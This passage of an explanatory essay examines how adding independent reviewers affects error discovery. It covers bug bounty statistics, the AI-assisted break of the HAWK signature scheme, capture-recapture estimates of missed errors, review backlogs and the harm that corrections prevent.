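Pairs of reviews that a detector flagged as AI-written overlapped 4.5 percentage points more than unflagged pairs on the same paper. But overlap also rose among unflagged pairs, from 10.8% to 14.5%. Either reviewers are using AI in ways that the detector misses, or something else is also making reviews more alike. Gusev discloses that AI models wrote all of the study's code and text, so its figures deserve the same caution as other AI output. Repeating the analysis on a sample with three other models also showed an increase.

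### Why new people help more than extra effort

The basic formula gives almost proportional returns when each error is very hard to find. If each reviewer has a 0.1% chance of finding a certain bug, ten reviewers have about a 1% chance and twenty have about a 2% chance. Returns fall once the group has found many of the errors it can find. A short report with a dozen errors reaches that point much sooner than a large website that changes every week. The bug bounty study by Maillart and colleagues, in which discoveries grew slightly faster than the number of researchers, therefore does not necessarily contradict the idea of falling returns.

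For any one person, returns fall quickly. Maillart and colleagues collected the dates and amounts of rewards from the 35 programs, up to February 2016. They then examined how far individual researchers got in each program:

- The frequency with which researchers reached a *k*th bug fell roughly as *k* to the power −1.85. A tenth bug was only about 28% as common as a fifth.
- Researchers' total reward rose as *k* to the power 1.40, because later bugs tended to pay more.
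- The product of the two, a measure of expected payoff, fell as *k* to the power −0.45. Each doubling of *k* cut it by about 27%.

When the researchers repeated the calculation for all programs combined, the expected payoff rose slightly with each further bug. Bounty hunters therefore had a reason to leave a program they had already searched and start on another.

Maillart and colleagues, like Raymond, attribute this to differences in people's skills, and add that people cannot easily acquire new ones. They recommend that programs focus on recruiting people who have never looked at the software rather than on keeping those who have already done well. This seems sensible, but they had no data on how long anyone searched, so they could not tell whether people had run out of ideas or found better-paid work elsewhere.

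*The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) measured more directly how hard flaws are to find. It counted how often a second person independently reported the same flaw, because an easy flaw should attract several reports. The study covered 25,358 security reports on Chromium, the open-source basis of Google's Chrome browser, and 6,066 on Firefox.

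In the versions that ordinary people use, only about 9% of the flaws in either browser had a second finder. Most second reports came within days of the first, and few came later. Atefi and colleagues conclude that a limited number of flaws are easy to find, while others may stay hidden for a long time. Part of the decline happens because nobody can find a flaw again once developers fix it, but the researchers still saw a steep fall in the first few days when they did not adjust for fixes.

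They also found that outsiders and the browsers' own staff reported significantly different types of flaws, which again fits Raymond's argument. For example, the most common flaw in Chromium's internal reports was a program reading or writing outside its allotted memory, while outsiders most often reported a program using memory it had already released.

Outsiders did not always look where attackers did. In Firefox, relatively few of the outsiders' reports concerned the component that attackers exploited most often. But the researchers could identify only 18 exploited flaws, so this could be chance.

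### HAWK: a flaw that two years of expert review missed

HAWK is a method for producing digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) explains that an international team designed HAWK to remain secure against quantum computers. It became a candidate for a US government standard. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the selection, publishes the candidates so that anyone can try to break them.

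HAWK survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Then one researcher and an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, found a much faster attack in about 60 hours, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, and mostly helped the model organise its work. Using the model cost about $100,000.

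HAWK relies on the difficulty of a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier research had proved that an attacker who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice could attack the system, but had not established whether HAWK's lattice had one that could be found efficiently. Mythos found one, which cut the expected number of steps needed to recover a secret key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, or about 67 million times fewer. Larger versions are still impractical to attack, but they would need keys twice as long to be as secure as intended. That removes much of HAWK's appeal, which was its efficiency.

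The attack on HAWK did not require new mathematics. The cryptographer Matthew Green writes in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that it applied well-known tools much more thoroughly than anyone had before. He adds that too few people have studied problems like this one for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remain. So HAWK may have had too few reviewers as well as a flaw that was hard to see.

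It isn't clear how many experts seriously tried to break HAWK. If there were 50 and each had a 1% chance of finding this attack, the chance that all of them would miss it was 61%. Two years without a successful attack was therefore weaker evidence than it sounded. To have a 50% chance of finding the attack, NIST would have needed about 69 such experts, or one expert with a 50% chance of finding it alone.

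Even Mythos nearly missed the key idea. Two copies began to investigate it, and one rejected it as infeasible before the other found a way to make it work.

The open process did help. NIST had published HAWK's design, so Anthropic was able to attack it and found the flaw before anyone relied on the system.

### Estimating how many errors remain

Two reviewers can estimate how many errors they have both missed by comparing their lists. The method, capture-recapture, comes from ecology. Biologists catch and mark some fish, release them, and later see what share of a second catch has marks. For errors, the formula is

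*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of errors that the two reviewers find, *m* is the number that both find, and *N* is the estimated total.

Suppose the first reviewer finds 20 errors, the second finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's errors, so a reasonable guess is that they found half of all errors. If 15 is half, the total is 30. The two reviewers have found 25 different errors (20 + 15 − 10), so about five remain unfound.

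Multiplying the number of errors each of two reviewers finds, then dividing by the number both find, gives a good estimate of the total only if one reviewer finding an error doesn't change the chance that the other finds it. Shared blind spots break that assumption. Suppose a document has 100 errors, and both reviewers have a 0.6 chance of finding each of the same 50 but never find the rest. Each will find about 30, and about 18 will be on both lists. The formula gives 30 × 30 / 18 = 50, which leaves out the 50 errors that neither reviewer can find. Even if the reviewers had a small chance of finding those, the estimate would still be too low, because both would tend to find the same easy errors.

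Gusev's figures show how misleading the formula could be. For ICLR 2026, the average review had 7.2 criticisms and two reviews of the same paper shared an average of 0.61, which would imply about 85 possible criticisms per paper. For 2027, the figures were 7.3 and 1.10, which would imply about 49. The estimate probably fell because reviewers became more alike and so shared more criticisms, since papers are unlikely to have improved so much in one year.

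Estimates can also be too high. If one reviewer checks only the references and the other only the arithmetic, their lists will hardly overlap, even if together they have found nearly all the errors. False positives have the same effect, since two reviewers are unlikely to report the same one.

Litvak suggests another way to estimate the number of errors in real papers. If reviewers find 10% of the planted errors of some type, the estimate for that type is ten times the number of real errors they find. But this fails for any type that nobody finds, because any multiple of zero is zero. Planted errors can at least show that reviewers miss that type, as Litvak's seven missed omissions did.

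### When reports arrive faster than people can judge them

Finding a possible error can now take less time than confirming it. Mythos also found a better attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used encryption standard. According to Anthropic, the model took a week to find the attack, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. The HAWK attack was easier to confirm because anyone could run it on a small version of the system and see whether it recovered the key.

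If a team can judge 10 reports a week and 12 arrive, the backlog grows by two a week. After a year, 104 reports are waiting, and a new one waits more than ten weeks. If arrivals then fall to 10 a week, the backlog stays at 104.

Delays become serious even before that point, because reports arrive irregularly. In the standard queueing model with random arrivals and random handling times, the average time in weeks from arrival to decision is 1 / (weekly capacity − weekly arrivals). A team that can handle 10 reports a week takes an average of half a week to decide on a report if 8 arrive each week, two weeks if 9.5 arrive, and ten weeks if 9.9 arrive.

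Extra reviewers who submit reports but don't help judge them can reduce the number of errors that get fixed. Suppose a team can judge 50 reports a week and receives 50, of which 15% identify real errors. It confirms 7.5 errors a week. If new reviewers double the reports to 100 but only 10% identify real errors, the team still judges 50 and confirms only five.

Reviewers with too much to check may approve items with hardly any examination. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) models careful review as limited by time. The number of items multiplied by the time each one needs cannot exceed the time reviewers have. Beyond that limit, they have to skip some items or spend less time on each. Naito cites research finding that patent examiners searched less and granted more patents, with lower average validity, after promotions that gave them fewer hours per application.

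An organisation may not notice that its reviewers are catching a smaller share of errors, because it sees only the errors they catch. Suppose 100 of 1,000 documents contain an error, and reviewers catch 80 of them. The number of documents then doubles, and the hurried reviewers catch only 40% of the 200 errors. They still report 80 errors, but they now miss 120 instead of 20.

Naito also argues that hiring only postpones the problem. If the work grows by 30% a year and the number of reviewers otherwise stays constant, doubling the number of reviewers once postpones the problem by 2.6 years. Even a permanent 95% cut in the work postpones it by only 11.4 years. Slowing the growth helps much more, for example by limiting how many items each person can submit. In 2026, arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month.

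These results depend on the assumption that the work grows exponentially while reviewing capacity grows by at most a steady amount each year. Naito acknowledges that the model is uncalibrated. If AI could do more of the judging, capacity might grow as fast as the work. Naito replies that someone would have to verify the AI's judgements, and excludes fields where software can check the results mechanically. This exclusion is important, as curl's automated tests show. The model fits a policy consultation better, because no program can test whether an omission matters.

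### How much harm a correction prevents

A correct report that survives the queue can still arrive too late to help. A rough formula for the share of total harm that corrections prevent is

harm prevented ≈ coverage × effect × share of the harm still to come

Coverage is the share of harmful errors that get a correction. Effect is how much a correction reduces the harm that would otherwise follow it.

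Suppose, using invented numbers, that 40% of false posts about a medicine get a correction, that 20% of a post's harm is still to come when the correction appears, and that the correction halves this remaining harm. Corrections then prevent 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 4% of the total harm.

Under the basic formula, doubling the number of reviewers would raise coverage to at most 64%, since two independent groups would both miss 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the posts. That would prevent 6.4% of the harm. If the extra reports also lengthened the queue, so that 10% of the harm was still to come when posts were corrected, corrections would prevent 3.2%, less than with the original number of reviewers. Keeping the original reviewers but correcting posts when 80% of the harm was still to come would prevent 16%.

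The formula treats every error as equally harmful. Reviewers who deal with the most dangerous errors first will prevent more harm than the formula predicts, and those who correct only the easy ones may prevent less.

How much a delay matters also depends on how quickly the harm happens. If half of the remaining harm from a false post occurs every six hours, a correction after 12 hours can prevent at most 25% of the harm, and one after a day about 6%. For a draft policy that takes effect in a year, a correction two weeks after publication can still prevent nearly all of the harm.
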